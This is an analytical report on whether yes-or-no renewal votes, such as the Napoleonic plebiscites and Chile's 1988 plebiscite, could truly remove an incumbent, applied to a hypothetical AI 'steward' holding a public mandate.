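# Renewal votes and the rubber-stamp problem: could a public refuse an AI steward another term?

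## What a renewal vote is, and when it is a rubber stamp

A renewal vote is a yes-or-no public vote on whether an incumbent keeps its mandate, with no rival on the ballot. The mandate is the incumbent's authority, along with its scope and end date. Emperors, presidents and judges have faced such votes since Napoleon's time, and few have lost. Some proposals would now give a highly capable AI, here called a "steward", binding authority to act on people's behalf in certain public matters for a fixed period. The public would then vote on whether to let it continue.

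No AI steward exists. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines a hypothetical one, called a "bounded superintelligent authority", whose mandate is constitutionally limited and must be periodically reauthorized. The nearest real case, though not a close one, is probably Diella, an AI-generated "minister" that Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced in September 2025 to handle public procurement, according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). On 8 October 2026 Albania's Constitutional Court rejected a request by 39 opposition lawmakers to annul decrees linked to the appointment. But the court also stressed that the use of AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026).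 If so, Diella has no power of its own that a vote could renew.

The evidence on renewal votes therefore has to come from human officeholders. The political scientist Adam Przeworski, in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, calls a regime democratic if and only if people are free to choose governments, which includes being free to remove them. A renewal vote is appealing because it seems to preserve the freedom to remove a government even when there is only one candidate. It does so only if the public could actually vote that candidate down.

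### Elections, referendums and plebiscites

In an election among rivals, a vote against the incumbent is also a vote for somebody else, and the result decides who governs next. In a renewal vote, a No removes the incumbent without choosing a replacement, so who governs next depends on the fallback, meaning whatever happens if the vote is No. An older institution might take over, a new election might follow, or nobody may have planned anything. People who dislike an incumbent can still vote to keep it because they fear the fallback more.

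Silagadze and Gherghina, in *Referendum Policies across Political Systems*, treat a referendum's focus on policy as one of the attributes that distinguish it from an election. If voters reject a new nuclear plant, the government that proposed it can stay in office. A renewal vote also differs from a typical referendum in that a Yes, not a No, keeps things as they are, so any caution that makes voters reject novelties would favour the incumbent.

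"Plebiscite" is a messier word. Biagi (2016), in *Plebiscite*, lists several meanings. In Iceland's constitution it means a vote on recalling the president, in Australian convention a national vote that does not amend the constitution, and in Colombian law a vote on a decision of the executive. Some scholars would drop the word, and Elkins and Hudson, in *The constitutional referendum in historical perspective*, see little practical difference between a plebiscite and a referendum. Biagi takes the French and Italian votes of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries as his models and sorts plebiscites by purpose: some decide who owns a territory, some decide the form of government, and some, which he calls "personalistic", express trust in one leader. That category is broad, and he includes Britain's 2016 vote on leaving the European Union in it. A narrower sense is more useful here, so from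 now on "plebiscite" means a public vote in which the ruler who gains from a Yes chooses the question and the date.

By this definition, a vote can be both a plebiscite and a renewal vote, as when a ruler chooses a convenient moment to ask the country whether he should stay. A renewal vote whose date and wording were fixed years earlier is not a plebiscite. Elkins and Hudson think that elites who are free to choose probably put a question to the public only when they are reasonably certain of the answer. If so, a ruler's unbroken run of victories partly reflects good timing, because he avoided the votes he would have lost. A fixed date takes that choice away, as long as the incumbent cannot cancel the vote.

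Still, rulers misjudge, and some plebiscites are real contests. Biagi's clearest example is Charles de Gaulle, who put a reform of the regions and the Senate to French voters in April 1969. Two days before the vote, he announced that he would leave office at once if a majority disavowed him. He resigned after 52.4% voted No. Biagi explains that France had organised parties, a critical press and almost no possibility of fraud. So we need a criterion other than a vote's name to tell whether the incumbent can lose it.

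### Przeworski's three marks

The best-known criterion is Przeworski's. Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland (2010), in *Democracy and dictatorship revisited*, credit him with three marks of contested office, which he set out in 1991:

1. Nobody knows the outcome before the vote.
2. The winner actually takes office, so an incumbent who loses has to yield.
3. Votes that meet both conditions recur at regular and known intervals.

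*Classifying Political Regimes* (Alvarez, Cheibub and colleagues, 1996), an earlier paper that Przeworski co-wrote, explains how much each mark demands. Uncertainty requires only some chance that the incumbent loses. Most people regard Argentina under President Arturo Illia (1963–66) as democratic, although the country's largest party could not run, because Illia won with only 26.2% of the vote and might have lost. Mexico's elections failed this test because everybody knew that the ruling PRI would win, even though no party was banned. To illustrate the requirement that losing incumbents yield office, the paper describes a Salvadoran dictator who in 1929 announced the country's first free and honest election, in a decree whose last point stationed soldiers at the polling places in case the opposition won. The repetition requirement rules out elections whose winners then make it impossible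 for themselves to lose the next one.

This has to be adapted for a renewal vote, because Cheibub and colleagues count an election as contested only if more than one party competes. An election with a single list on the ballot fails, so no renewal vote could qualify, however free. One way around this is to treat No as the rival. A renewal vote is then *contestable* if opponents can organise for a No, win, and see the result carried out. Repetition means that a Yes grants one further term, during which the incumbent cannot abolish or bias the next vote.

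The weak spot in the adaptation is that somebody has to campaign for a No, usually without any prospect of governing afterwards. A rival party in an ordinary election wants the office for itself, which gives it a standing reason to raise money, dig up failures and knock on doors.

### Why a high Yes share proves little

An incumbent who wins renewal with 90% of the vote may well have the public's approval, and nothing in the idea of democracy forbids popular incumbents to keep winning. But incumbents who cannot be removed also win. Cheibub and colleagues describe two kinds of regime as "observationally equivalent": those whose rulers keep winning because they are popular and would step down if they lost, and those whose rulers hold elections only because they know they will not lose.

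The papers' standard example is Botswana. When they were written, it had held eight multi-party elections since independence in 1966, with little visible repression and no apparent fraud, and the same party had won every one by a wide margin. It might have been like Japan, where the Liberal Democrats governed from 1955 until they lost in 1993 and let their opponents take over. Or it might have been like Malaysia, where the government failed to win a majority of votes in 1969 and responded by declaring a state of emergency, closing parliament and rewriting the constitution. Both papers classed Botswana as a dictatorship, because that was the more cautious mistake, and flagged the case as one they could not decide. In 2024 the party did lose, and it gave up office. By the rule the papers applied to Japan, Botswana had been a democracy all along (assuming the electoral rules had stayed the same),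 but nobody could have known this from more than fifty years of election results.

Proof that a vote was manipulated does not show that the public opposed the result. Biagi notes that the authorities under Napoleon worked hard to make sure he won his plebiscites and left the results in no doubt, but he thinks a significant majority of the French sincerely supported him.

Very large majorities have not been a sign of a healthy contest, and they may be a warning sign. Alvarez and colleagues used Bayes's rule to estimate that ruling parties with more than two-thirds of the seats in the legislature lose office through an election 12.1% of the time. They take this as support for classing perpetual winners as dictatorships. That inference is weaker than the estimate itself, because a party that rarely loses may simply be popular, which was the original puzzle. The estimate is also based on legislative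 seats, which are not the same as shares of a yes-or-no vote.

### A working test

The following test expresses in numbers how the vote would have gone if most people had wanted the incumbent out. It is original to this report and is not an established measure.

Let *a* be the chance that Yes wins when most people privately want renewal. Let *b* be the chance that Yes wins when most people privately do not. A vote is a rubber stamp if it would return a Yes either way, which is to say if *a* is high and *b* is close to it. Now let *p* be an observer's confidence, before the vote, that the majority wants renewal. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the confidence the observer should have after seeing a Yes:

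*ap* / (*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*))

An observer with no idea whether the majority wants renewal starts at *p* = 50%. Assume that a steward most people want always wins, so *a* = 1. If a steward most people don't want would still win 95% of the time (*b* = 0.95), a Yes leaves the observer only 51% confident that the majority wants renewal, and the country has learned almost nothing from the vote. If *b* = 0.10, the same Yes raises that confidence to 91%. The pattern is similar for a sceptic who starts at 20%, who ends at 21% in the first case and 71% in the second.

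The test also shows why outside observers can't identify a rubber stamp from results alone. If the public very probably likes an incumbent (*p* = 95%) and the vote is honest, with *b* = 0.10, Yes will win about 95.5% of the time. If the public is equally likely to like or dislike the incumbent (*p* = 50%) and *b* = 0.95, Yes will win 97.5% of the time. The two would look the same in a list of results. Unlike Przeworski's first mark, the test allows a vote to be nearly certain to return a Yes without being a rubber stamp, provided that the result would have been different had opinion been different.

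Repeating the vote does not help much either. Suppose that opinion stays the same and that each vote is an independent draw with *b* = 0.95. Ten Yes results in a row would then raise an observer's confidence from 50% to about 63%, well below what a single vote with *b* = 0.10 achieves. Even 63% is too high, because whatever blocked a No the first time is likely to be there the next nine times, so the votes are not really independent evidence.

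*b* is hard to estimate because nobody directly observes what most people privately want. Approval rates are a convenient but imperfect proxy. Silagadze and Gherghina studied 620 national referendums held in Europe, excluding Switzerland, between 1793 and 2017. They found that 94.2% passed under authoritarian regimes, 79.3% in countries in transition and 48.0% in democracies. Elkins and Hudson studied 644 constitutional votes worldwide and also found that amendments pass less often in more democratic countries, though they found no such pattern for wholly new constitutions.

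I would expect *b* to be higher in the authoritarian cases, but these percentages do not measure it. → 

The questions put to voters differ between democracies and authoritarian regimes. Citizens' groups started 47.4% of the votes in democracies and none under authoritarian rule. A fair number of proposals also failed only because too few people turned out. For a particular vote, better evidence on *b* is whether No has ever won under the same rules, who counts the ballots, and what opponents may do during the campaign.

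### Two routes to a formality

A high *b* can come about in two ways. In the first, people cannot safely vote No, officials do not count the No votes honestly, or the ruler does not carry out the result. Fear alone can make people vote Yes when they want to vote No, which scholars call preference falsification. On dishonest counting, Alvarez and colleagues repeat the story that the Nicaraguan ruler Somoza told an opponent he might have won the voting, but Somoza had won the counting. Even when a No is counted honestly, the ruler may not fully carry it out. In 1980 Uruguay's voters rejected a constitution that the military regime had proposed, but Elkins and Hudson report that the regime put some of the changes into effect anyway.

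In other votes, the ballot is secret, the count is honest and the incumbent would leave after losing, but hardly anyone campaigns for a No. Few voters know how the incumbent has performed, and nobody has described a bearable fallback. Dissatisfaction may be widespread but too mild to make anyone act. *b* is then high even though election monitors would find nothing wrong. Votes on a steward might be especially prone to this. Rost points out that delegation works when those who delegate can monitor the agent and judge its performance, and that a large enough gap in ability undermines both.

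The two situations need different remedies. Secret ballots and independent counting do not create an opposition, and public money for a No campaign is wasted if the ruler will ignore the result. The situations can also be hard to tell apart, because people have little reason to campaign for a No that they expect to go uncounted or unenforced. People who seem content or apathetic may have reasonably concluded that campaigning is pointless, so it helps to find out what happened to the last people who tried.

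## The plebiscites of Napoleon and Napoleon III, 1800–1870

Between 1800 and 1870, two French rulers, Napoleon Bonaparte and his nephew Louis-Napoléon, held seven yes-or-no votes on their own power and won all of them. Each was a plebiscite in the narrow sense used here. Historians have checked some of the official figures against surviving records.

| Vote | Question | Method | Official Yes | Official No |
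|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | Accept a constitution naming Bonaparte First Consul | Open register | 3,011,007 | 1,562 |
| 1802 | Make him consul for life | Open register | 3,653,600 | 8,272 |
| 1804 | Make the title of emperor hereditary in his family | Open register | about 3.5 million | 2,569 |
| 1815 | Accept a revised imperial constitution | Open register | about 1.5 million | about 5,700 |
| 1851 | Keep Louis-Napoléon in power and let him write a constitution | Ballot paper (open register for the army and navy) | 7,481,231 | 647,292 |
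| 1852 | Restore the hereditary empire | Ballot paper | 7,824,189 | 253,145 |
| 1870 | Approve ten years of liberal reforms and a revised constitution | Ballot paper | about 7.35 million | just over 1.5 million |

### Four votes on open registers

Bonaparte took power in a coup in November 1799. A month later his government put a new constitution to a popular vote, which named him First Consul for ten years. Its preface declared the Revolution over, according to Liberty, Equality, Fraternity's *The Constitution of the Year VIII (the fourth since 1791) is submitted*, a page in an online archive on the period. The government declared the constitution in force on 24 December, when voting had barely begun in much of the country, and published the result on 7 February 1800.

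In principle, nearly all men aged 21 or over could vote. Town halls, courts, notaries and other offices kept two registers open for several days, one for Yes and one for No. A voter went to whichever office suited him and, instead of using a ballot paper, wrote his name, address and occupation in one of the registers. The next three votes worked in much the same way.

In May 1802 the Senate offered Bonaparte a second ten-year term. He replied that he would accept only if the people wanted it, but his Council of State then drafted a question asking whether he should be consul for life. Voters never got to choose the ten-year term. This time Bonaparte waited for the count before taking the title, but in May 1804 the Senate made him emperor before the registers opened, and the question covered only whether his family would inherit the throne.

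Napoleon was already back in power when he held the vote of 1815, having returned from exile on Elba in March. He asked the country to accept the "Additional Act", a more liberal version of the imperial constitution, and in practice to accept him as well. Elections to the new legislature were held in May, while voting on the Act was still under way. On 1 June he announced that voters had approved the Act, and on 18 June he lost the battle of Waterloo.

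### What the ministry added in 1800

For a long time historians had only the government's figure for the first vote. In 1972 the historian Claude Langlois reported finding about 1.55 million real Yes votes in the archived returns, roughly half the official number. The interior ministry, headed by Napoleon's brother Lucien Bonaparte, had invented the rest. Its officials added some 900,000 votes to the civilian returns, department by department, and credited the army and navy with about half a million more, although few servicemen had voted. Rabnett's essay *Support for Napoleon's Empire*, which relies heavily on the historian Martyn Lyons, accordingly gives a Yes vote of just over 1.5 million.

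The fraud doubled the published turnout but barely changed the Yes share, which was 99.90% on Langlois's figures and 99.95% on Lucien's. Lucien's officials did not change the number of No votes, which was only 1,562. If about six million men could vote (nobody kept a reliable national list), the real turnout was around a quarter and the published one around a half. Just over two million men had voted on the Jacobins' constitution in 1793, so an honest count would have shown that fewer people voted under the new regime than under the radicals whose Revolution it had just declared finished. Lucien probably wanted to avoid that embarrassment.

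A ministry that could add more than 1.4 million votes without anyone proving it for 170 years could also have hidden a sizeable No majority, so *b* in the earlier test (the chance of a Yes when most people privately want a No) was close to 1. The fraud doesn't show that most of the French opposed the constitution. Langlois could measure the fraud because the returns survived. Without such records, analysts have to look for statistical traces of added votes, as they did after Russia's 2020 vote.

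### The risk of signing No

A man who signed the No register gave his name and address to officials who answered to Bonaparte. Rabnett reports that local authorities and the secret police noted, watched and harassed such men. After a bomb nearly killed Bonaparte in December 1800, anyone the police regarded as an enemy also risked deportation or indefinite imprisonment. The newspapers, which might have argued for a No, were censored. Somebody who disliked Bonaparte could easily avoid the risks of voting No by staying at home. A later section discusses why people go further and vote for something they oppose.

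Still, fear of the No register can't explain the result of 1802. The Yes vote rose from a real 1.55 million in 1800 to an official 3.65 million, and a man who wanted to avoid trouble could have stayed at home in either year. Between the two votes, Bonaparte had beaten the Austrians in Italy, made peace with Britain and signed the Concordat, an agreement with the Pope that restored ordinary Catholic worship. Rabnett treats the victories and the Concordat as sources of genuine support, alongside a wish for order after the unstable governments of the 1790s. Pressure to sign Yes may have grown too, since Bonaparte now appointed the prefect who ran each department and who had every reason to deliver a good total. But pressure alone seems unlikely to have produced an extra two million signatures.

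It is less clear what those signatures meant. The liberal politician Camille Jordan voted Yes, then published an anonymous pamphlet, *Vrai sens du vote national sur le consulat à vie* ("The true meaning of the national vote on the life consulship"), in which he admitted following the crowd but claimed higher motives. He hoped that free institutions would come next. The Marquis de Lafayette wanted much the same thing but voted No, noting that he could not support a life consulship until public liberty had sufficient guarantees. So two men with similar views signed opposite registers. The total did not record Jordan's condition, which is presumably why he wrote the pamphlet.

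### Who stayed at home

If opponents mostly stayed away, abstentions are a better guide to dissent than No votes. Abstention varied by region. Liberty, Equality, Fraternity's *Abstention Rate in Napoleonic Plebiscites* reproduces a map by the historian Frédéric Bluche that shades the areas where more than 80% of voters abstained. Enthusiasm was greatest in the centre and in the east, a border region that mattered in Napoleon's wars. It was weakest in the west, where royalists had fought the Revolution. In Languedoc in 1815, many Protestants backed Napoleon, while Catholics, who were then royalist, abstained.

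Toulouse, a city with a strong Jacobin past, shows the same thing over time. Liberty, Equality, Fraternity's *Voting in Toulouse, 1793–1815* summarises figures that Lyons compiled. They show considerable support for Bonaparte in 1802, but two years later the empire attracted no more support there than the Jacobin republic had in the difficult days of 1793. The national Yes share meanwhile rose from 99.8% to 99.9%, so it gave no sign of the change in Toulouse.

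Abstention is an imperfect measure of opposition, because many people don't vote for reasons unrelated to politics. Only 1.1 million men voted on the constitution of 1795, when nobody had Bonaparte to fear. It would be wrong to count every absentee of 1800 as an opponent, and differences in abstention between places and years are more informative than the overall level. If four in five voters in a region stay at home while its neighbours turn out, the difference probably has a political cause.

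### After the coup of 1851

Louis-Napoléon first won power in a competitive election. In December 1848 he took about 5.4 million votes for president, roughly three-quarters of the total, against rivals who included the serving head of the government. His term was four years, and the constitution barred him from standing again for another four (*Les "2-Décembre" napoléoniens*, 2019). On 2 December 1851 he used the army to get around this limit. He dissolved the National Assembly and called a vote for 20 and 21 December on whether to keep him in power and let him write a new constitution that would give him a ten-year term.

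The same morning he restored universal male suffrage. A conservative assembly had taken the vote away from about 30% of the electorate in 1850, so even though he had just overthrown the constitution, he could present himself as the man who gave poorer voters their ballots back. The electoral rules of February 1852 gave the vote to every man aged 21 or over who had lived in one place for six months, according to *Les élections législatives de 1852* (2022).

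Louis-Napoléon first planned to use open registers again, and the armed forces voted that way. Within two days, his advisers persuaded him that such visible pressure would look terrible, so he gave civilians a secret ballot. Although soldiers and sailors had to sign their names, about 11% of the army and 24% of the navy voted No, against 8% of voters nationally. He later had the registers burned, saying that he did not want to know who had opposed him, but nobody could have counted on that when signing.

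Part of the explanation may be that the civilian ballot was not very free either. A third of the country was under martial law, most opposition newspapers had disappeared, and officials often visited voters at home in the days before the vote. Printed Yes slips were everywhere but No slips were scarce, which mattered most to men who could not write their own. Polling stations had no booths, which France did not require until 1913. The authorities arrested some 27,000 people after the coup and sent thousands of them to Algeria. Outright falsification of the count seems to have been rare, unlike in 1800.

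Contemporaries disagreed about how much this mattered. Victor Hugo, in exile, wrote that Louis-Napoléon had stolen every voter's vote. George Sand, also a republican, told the Italian revolutionary Giuseppe Mazzini in May 1852 that there had been terror and slander to excess, but that the people would have voted the same way without them. The result of 1848 gives her some support. But even if Sand was right about what people wanted, the vote could still have been a rubber stamp. The assembly had been dissolved, its leading members were under arrest and the army backed Louis-Napoléon, so it is hard to see how a No could have won and taken effect.

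### Counting the absentees again

Better records allow a more careful measure of dissent in 1851 than under the first Napoleon. One measure subtracts the No votes from the Yes votes and divides by the number of registered voters, so an abstention counts as halfway between a Yes and a No. By this measure, the national result in 1851 falls from 92% to a little under 70%. The department that included Paris scored 25.5%, the lowest in France. In the canton of Palluau, in the royalist west, 82% of registered voters abstained.

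The score also gives a rough check on the effect of martial law. Among departments that had not rebelled against the coup, those under martial law scored 68% and the rest scored 69%. If soldiers had frightened many people into voting Yes, one would expect a much higher score under martial law, though the departments differed in other ways. Some local figures do look suspicious. For example, the district around Béziers had risen against the coup, yet it scored 56%, far above the 39% for its department as a whole.

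The vote of November 1852, on restoring the empire, came after a year of repression and returned a Yes share of nearly 97%. Toulouse is again worth a closer look:

| Toulouse | 1851 | 1852 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered voters | 28,411 | 24,602 |
| Yes | 11,045 | 13,952 |
| No | 6,000 | 1,241 |
| Yes share of Yes and No votes | 65% | 92% |
| (Yes − No) ÷ registered | 18% | 52% |

Almost 4,000 names had disappeared from the city's electoral roll, and the number of No votes had fallen by nearly 80%. Strasbourg, Dijon and Limoges showed the same pattern. Some of this has innocent explanations. Officials had drawn up the 1851 rolls in a hurry, the government wanted dead men and convicts struck off, and some towns stopped listing soldiers, who voted separately. The economy had also improved. But towns where the 1851 vote had gone badly for the government also had reason to expect more attention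 from the authorities the next time.

Support fell elsewhere, as in the western canton of Cholet, where the Yes vote dropped from 4,015 to 2,538. Many royalists there had probably welcomed a coup against the republic without wanting a Bonaparte dynasty, and they stayed at home. The government seems to have understood this kind of protest, since it worried more about abstention than about No votes. Officials called out the names of voters on the first day and called the absentees again on the second.

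### The Yes of May 1870

Louis-Napoléon, now Emperor Napoleon III, did not hold another plebiscite for more than seventeen years. Article 5 of the 1852 constitution, quoted in the Conseil d'État's *Aux sources impériales de la démocratie libérale*, made him responsible to the French people and gave him the right to appeal to them at any time, but did not oblige him to do so. He could therefore claim to be accountable while deciding when the people would judge him. In the meantime he treated legislative elections as votes of confidence, with the government backing an official candidate in each district.

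By the end of the 1860s those elections were going badly for the government. In 1869 its candidates won about 4.4 million votes, roughly 57%, against about 3.3 million for their opponents. But on 8 May 1870 the emperor won over 82% in a plebiscite. According to Nathan's school textbook *Les Français et le vote de 1814 à 1870*, more than ten million men could vote by then, and most of them did.

The question had changed since 1869, when opponents had candidates to vote for, so the gap should not be read as a surge in popularity. Voters now had to give a single Yes or No to both the liberal reforms made since 1860 and a revised constitution. This is an example of bundling, or putting several measures to one vote so that popular ones carry an unpopular one. A liberal who disliked the emperor but welcomed a freer press had to endorse both or neither, and a republican who wanted the emperor gone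 could only say so by voting against the reforms.

In July France went to war with Prussia, and on 2 September the Prussians captured Napoleon III at Sedan. Two days later, less than four months after more than seven million people had voted Yes, a crowd in Paris helped to bring down the empire and proclaim a republic.

The Yes vote of May 1870 was reasonable evidence that most voters, in peacetime, preferred the reformed empire to whatever upheaval might follow a No. It could not show how many would still support the emperor after he lost a war. In February 1871, with part of the country under occupation, voters elected a new assembly of more than 600 members, at most a few dozen of them Bonapartists. Many who had voted Yes nine months earlier must have voted for other candidates. They may have changed their minds after the defeat, or they may never have cared much about the dynasty, and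 we cannot tell which from the plebiscite.

The local results were more useful than the national total. Paris, long the weak point of Bonapartist support, had voted No in May, and French regimes usually fell in Paris. The emperor's national majority of nearly six million did not protect him there.

### What a No would have changed

Kirsch argues in *Bonapartismus im Vergleich* that the Bonapartist votes confirmed a person and his programme and gave voters no real say. The strongest support for this comes from working out what would have happened if voters had said No.

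A No could have limited or embarrassed the ruler, but none of these votes offered a way to remove him, and in most cases he would have stayed in office. If voters had refused Bonaparte the consulship for life in 1802, he would have remained First Consul until the end of 1809 under his existing mandate. A No in 1804 would have left France with an emperor whose family had no approved claim to succeed him. When voters judged the new constitutional text in 1815, Napoleon already occupied the palace and commanded the army. In 1852 Louis-Napoléon already had a ten-year presidency. A No in 1870 would formally have kept the older, more authoritarian version of the constitution, with Napoleon III still on the throne, which was nearly the opposite of what the republicans who voted No wanted.

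The votes of 1800 and 1851 were different because each followed a coup that had destroyed the previous government. Rabnett points out that in 1800 nobody knew whether Bonaparte and his allies would hand power back after a No vote, or what disorder might follow if they did. Even a voter who thought the coup was wrong had a reason to accept it.

In his proclamation of 2 December 1851, Louis-Napoléon promised that if he failed to win a majority he would summon a new assembly and give it back the mandate he had received, though the ballot did not mention this. It was the only one of the seven votes in which the ruler plainly told the country he would give up power after a No. But he had just broken his oath to the constitution of 1848, and no court, assembly or army commander was still able to make him keep this promise.

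## Chile under Pinochet: two votes won and one lost

General Augusto Pinochet ruled Chile from the coup of September 1973 until March 1990, and he asked the country three times to vote Yes or No on his rule. He won in 1978 and 1980 but lost in 1988, and seventeen months later he handed the presidency to an elected successor. Because the ruler was the same each time, it is easier to see what difference the rules made. But Pinochet may also have been less popular by 1988, after a financial crash in 1982 threw a large share of Chilean workers out of their jobs and mass protests began the following year.

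| | January 1978 | September 1980 | October 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Back Pinochet against "international aggression" and affirm his government's legitimacy | Accept a new constitution, which also made him president for eight years | Make Pinochet president for another eight years |
| Electoral roll | None | None | New registers with 7,429,404 names |
| Campaign | Two weeks' notice, almost no chance to argue for a No | A month's notice, under emergency rule | Legal parties, rallies, nightly television time for both sides |
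| Who counted | Officials who answered to the government | Officials who answered to the government | Polling officials, with both sides watching, then an electoral court |
| Official result, as a share of all votes | Yes about 75%, No about 20% | Yes 65.7%, No 30.2% | Yes 43.0%, No 54.7% |

### Two votes without a register

In December 1977 the United Nations General Assembly condemned Chile's human rights record. Pinochet responded by calling a "national consultation" for 4 January 1978. A Yes vote both supported him in defending Chile's dignity against foreign aggression and affirmed his government's legitimacy, so people who wanted him gone had to appear to side with foreigners. The comptroller, whose job was to check that decrees were legal, objected to the decree calling the vote. Pinochet replaced him with a minister, Sergio Fernández, who approved it.

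Pinochet refused to call the vote a plebiscite because, he explained, a plebiscite would need electoral registers, an electoral law and proper polling places. The junta had destroyed the old registers after the coup. Any adult could vote by showing an identity card, and nobody outside the government could check how many people had voted. A study from the Arzobispado de Santiago, the capital's Catholic archdiocese, compared the consultation with Chile's traditional elections. It concluded that people had no chance to express themselves freely and that the authorities had acted as judges in their own cause.

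A No in the consultation would not have removed anybody. Penadés and Velasco (2023), in *The Effect of Referendums on Autocratic Survival*, note that it raised no policy or constitutional issue, and they think Pinochet wanted it partly to establish his pre-eminence over the rest of the junta, which consisted of the commanders of the army, navy, air force and national police. Opponents seem to have worried less about the count than about preference falsification, and one of their clandestine slogans was "Do not say YES when you mean NO".

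By September 1980 Pinochet no longer objected to holding a plebiscite without electoral registers. Voters cast a single Yes or No vote on three things: the permanent text of a new constitution, a set of transitional rules for the next eight or nine years, and Pinochet himself as president for that period. The French plebiscite of 1870 had bundled questions in the same way. Nuñez Tome's *El plebiscito presidencial de 1988*, a law-journal article sympathetic to the government, gives the Yes vote as 4,121,067, or 65.71%. Other accounts give 67%, because the government added blank ballots to the Yes total. If voters had rejected the constitution, the junta would have continued to rule without one.

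The two votes Pinochet won were probably rubber stamps, so they are weak evidence of what Chileans wanted. But the transitional rules that voters approved in 1980 included the clause under which he later lost office.

### A date and a fallback, eight years early

The rules provided for another vote before Pinochet's term ran out on 11 March 1989. The four commanders would unanimously propose one candidate for president. If they could not agree within 48 hours, a larger National Security Council would choose by majority. The vote had to take place between 30 and 60 days after publication of the decree calling it. Pinochet could pick the day within that window, but he could not delay the vote for a year or substitute a more popular question. The ballot carried the heading "Plebiscite – President of the Republic", the candidate's name, and the words Yes and No.

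Merloe writes in *Standing with Democracy over Military Dictatorship* that some members of the junta reportedly wanted to propose a civilian. Pinochet pushed through his own nomination instead. Merloe's account comes from the National Democratic Institute (NDI), an American organisation that helped the opposition.

The rules also settled what would follow the vote. If Yes won, the candidate would serve until March 1997. If No won, Pinochet would stay on for one more year, until 11 March 1990, and then give way to the winner of an open presidential election. Either way, Chile would elect a congress and the constitution would remain in force. The constitution didn't set a date for the open election, and in April 1988 the Constitutional Tribunal, a court that the same constitution had set up, ruled that the electoral law had to do so.

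Because the fallback was fixed in advance, a voter who disliked Pinochet but feared disorder knew roughly what a No would bring, and it was fairly mild. The fallback also gave Chile's opposition parties much the same reason to campaign as in an ordinary election, even though no rival was on the ballot. A No in October 1988 would not put them in office, but it would let them compete for it fourteen months later.

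The government's supporters had also committed to these terms. Before the vote, Nuñez Tome published the legal consequences of a Yes and of a No as two parallel lists of eleven points each. He warned that anyone who tried to force an outcome other than the one set out in the constitution would be entering dangerous territory. He was presumably thinking of opponents who wanted to replace the plebiscite with free elections, but the warning applied equally to a president who lost and refused to leave.

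### Safeguards, 1985 to 1988

A fixed date would have meant little if the government had counted the votes as it did in 1980. Under the government's first draft of the law on a new electoral court, the court would have started work with the first congressional elections, leaving the presidential plebiscite unsupervised. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled on 24 September 1985 that the court had to be in place for the plebiscite as well. Cruz-Coke Ossa discusses the ruling in *La sentencia del Tribunal Constitucional de 24 de septiembre de 1985*.

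A law of October 1986 then created new electoral registers, which held 6.5 million names by the end of June 1988, according to *Marco juridico-politico del plebiscito de 1988*. The total eventually passed 7.4 million, more than 92% of those eligible by Merloe's figures. The army and its allies registered their supporters, while a civic group called the Committee for Free Elections and a Catholic campaign went door to door to register everyone else. Nearly half the electorate may never have had the chance to vote before. Registration gave each polling table a list of names, so officials could no longer add votes without limit, as Lucien Bonaparte's ministry had done in 1800.

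Parties became legal again, but they took a long time to agree on whether to take part in the vote. Many wanted to hold out for free elections and feared that campaigning would make a rigged vote look respectable. In February 1988 fourteen parties formed a joint campaign for the No, and the number later rose to sixteen. Their supporters could now watch the voting and the count at every polling table.

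Under pressure at home and abroad, the government made its last concession in early August, when it agreed to give each side fifteen free minutes of television a night, as Kornbluh (2013) recounts in *Oscars*, a commentary on declassified American documents. The broadcasts ran for 27 days at about eleven at night, when the government probably hoped few people would be watching, but the No programmes became hugely popular. They were cheerful, with a rainbow logo and the slogan "Chile, joy is coming", and they said little about the dictatorship's crimes. They also had to deal with the fear that a No would bring back the upheaval under Salvador Allende, the socialist president whom the army had overthrown in 1973. The Yes programmes played on that fear with scenes of street violence.

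### Did the broadcasts decide it?

Two quantitative studies suggest that the No broadcasts won votes. In *Can television bring down a dictator?*, González and Prem (2018) combined national surveys from before the vote with official electoral data and found that greater exposure to television went with more votes for the opposition. The effect appeared large compared with similar estimates from democracies. In a working-paper version, they add that firms linked to Pinochet lost stock-market value after the broadcasts began, which suggests that investors thought the programmes mattered.

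The political scientist Taylor Boas used a survey taken after the vote to compare people who had watched the campaign advertising with otherwise similar people who had not, a method known as matching. The No advertising made people more likely to vote against Pinochet, while the Yes advertising had no discernible effect. One plausible reason is that Chileans had been hearing the government's case for fifteen years, whereas the opposition's programmes were new.

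Neither design is an experiment. People who watched more television may have differed in ways that the data didn't capture, and people interviewed after an upset may misremember what they watched or how they voted. The advertising could also have won many votes without deciding the result. The No side won by 848,469 votes, so about 424,000 people, just under 6% of those who voted, would have had to switch to Yes to reverse it. A smaller effect could still be large by the standards of research on political advertising.

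Genaro Arriagada, who ran the No campaign, thought people gave its advertisements too much credit. He called the film *No*, which told the story as a triumph of marketing, a gross oversimplification because it left out the registration drive, the surveys and the poll watching. He had an interest in defending his organisation, but he was probably right that the broadcasts could not have won the vote alone, since viewers who were won over in September 1988 could vote only if they had already registered.

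### Two counts that the government did not control

The opposition had learned from the Philippines, where a count by volunteers had helped show in 1986 that the dictator Ferdinand Marcos had lost. In Chile, two groups counted votes independently of the government, using different methods.

The No campaign planned to count every vote by putting poll-watchers at all of the roughly 22,000 polling tables, which would take more than 100,000 volunteers, and collecting a copy of each table's official results sheet. The Committee for Free Elections, which took no side, instead sent teams to a representative sample of about a tenth of the tables. Both had backup generators, which they needed when the power failed on the night of the vote.

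A tenth of the tables was more than enough to show which side had won. Even if the No share varied widely between tables, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a random sample of 2,200 tables would estimate the national share to within about 0.6 points 95% of the time, and the actual gap between No and Yes was nearly 12 points. A random sample also avoids a weakness of full counts, in which the first tables to report may not be typical. Early in the evening the No campaign announced a lead of 62% to 37% from its first 531,000 votes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Both Sides Say They're Ahead in Chilean Vote* (1988), which overstated the final No share by about seven points.

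Former Spanish prime minister Adolfo Suarez (1988), in *Statement by International Observer Delegation*, reported that his team of 60 observers from 23 countries had visited 10% of the polling sites. He called the vote free and fair. But NDI, which organised his delegation, had also given money and campaign advice to the No side, so an angry government could easily have dismissed the delegation's verdict. Kornbluh puts NDI's total spending in Chile at about $1.6 million. The two Chilean counts were harder to dismiss because anyone could compare them with the official sheets.

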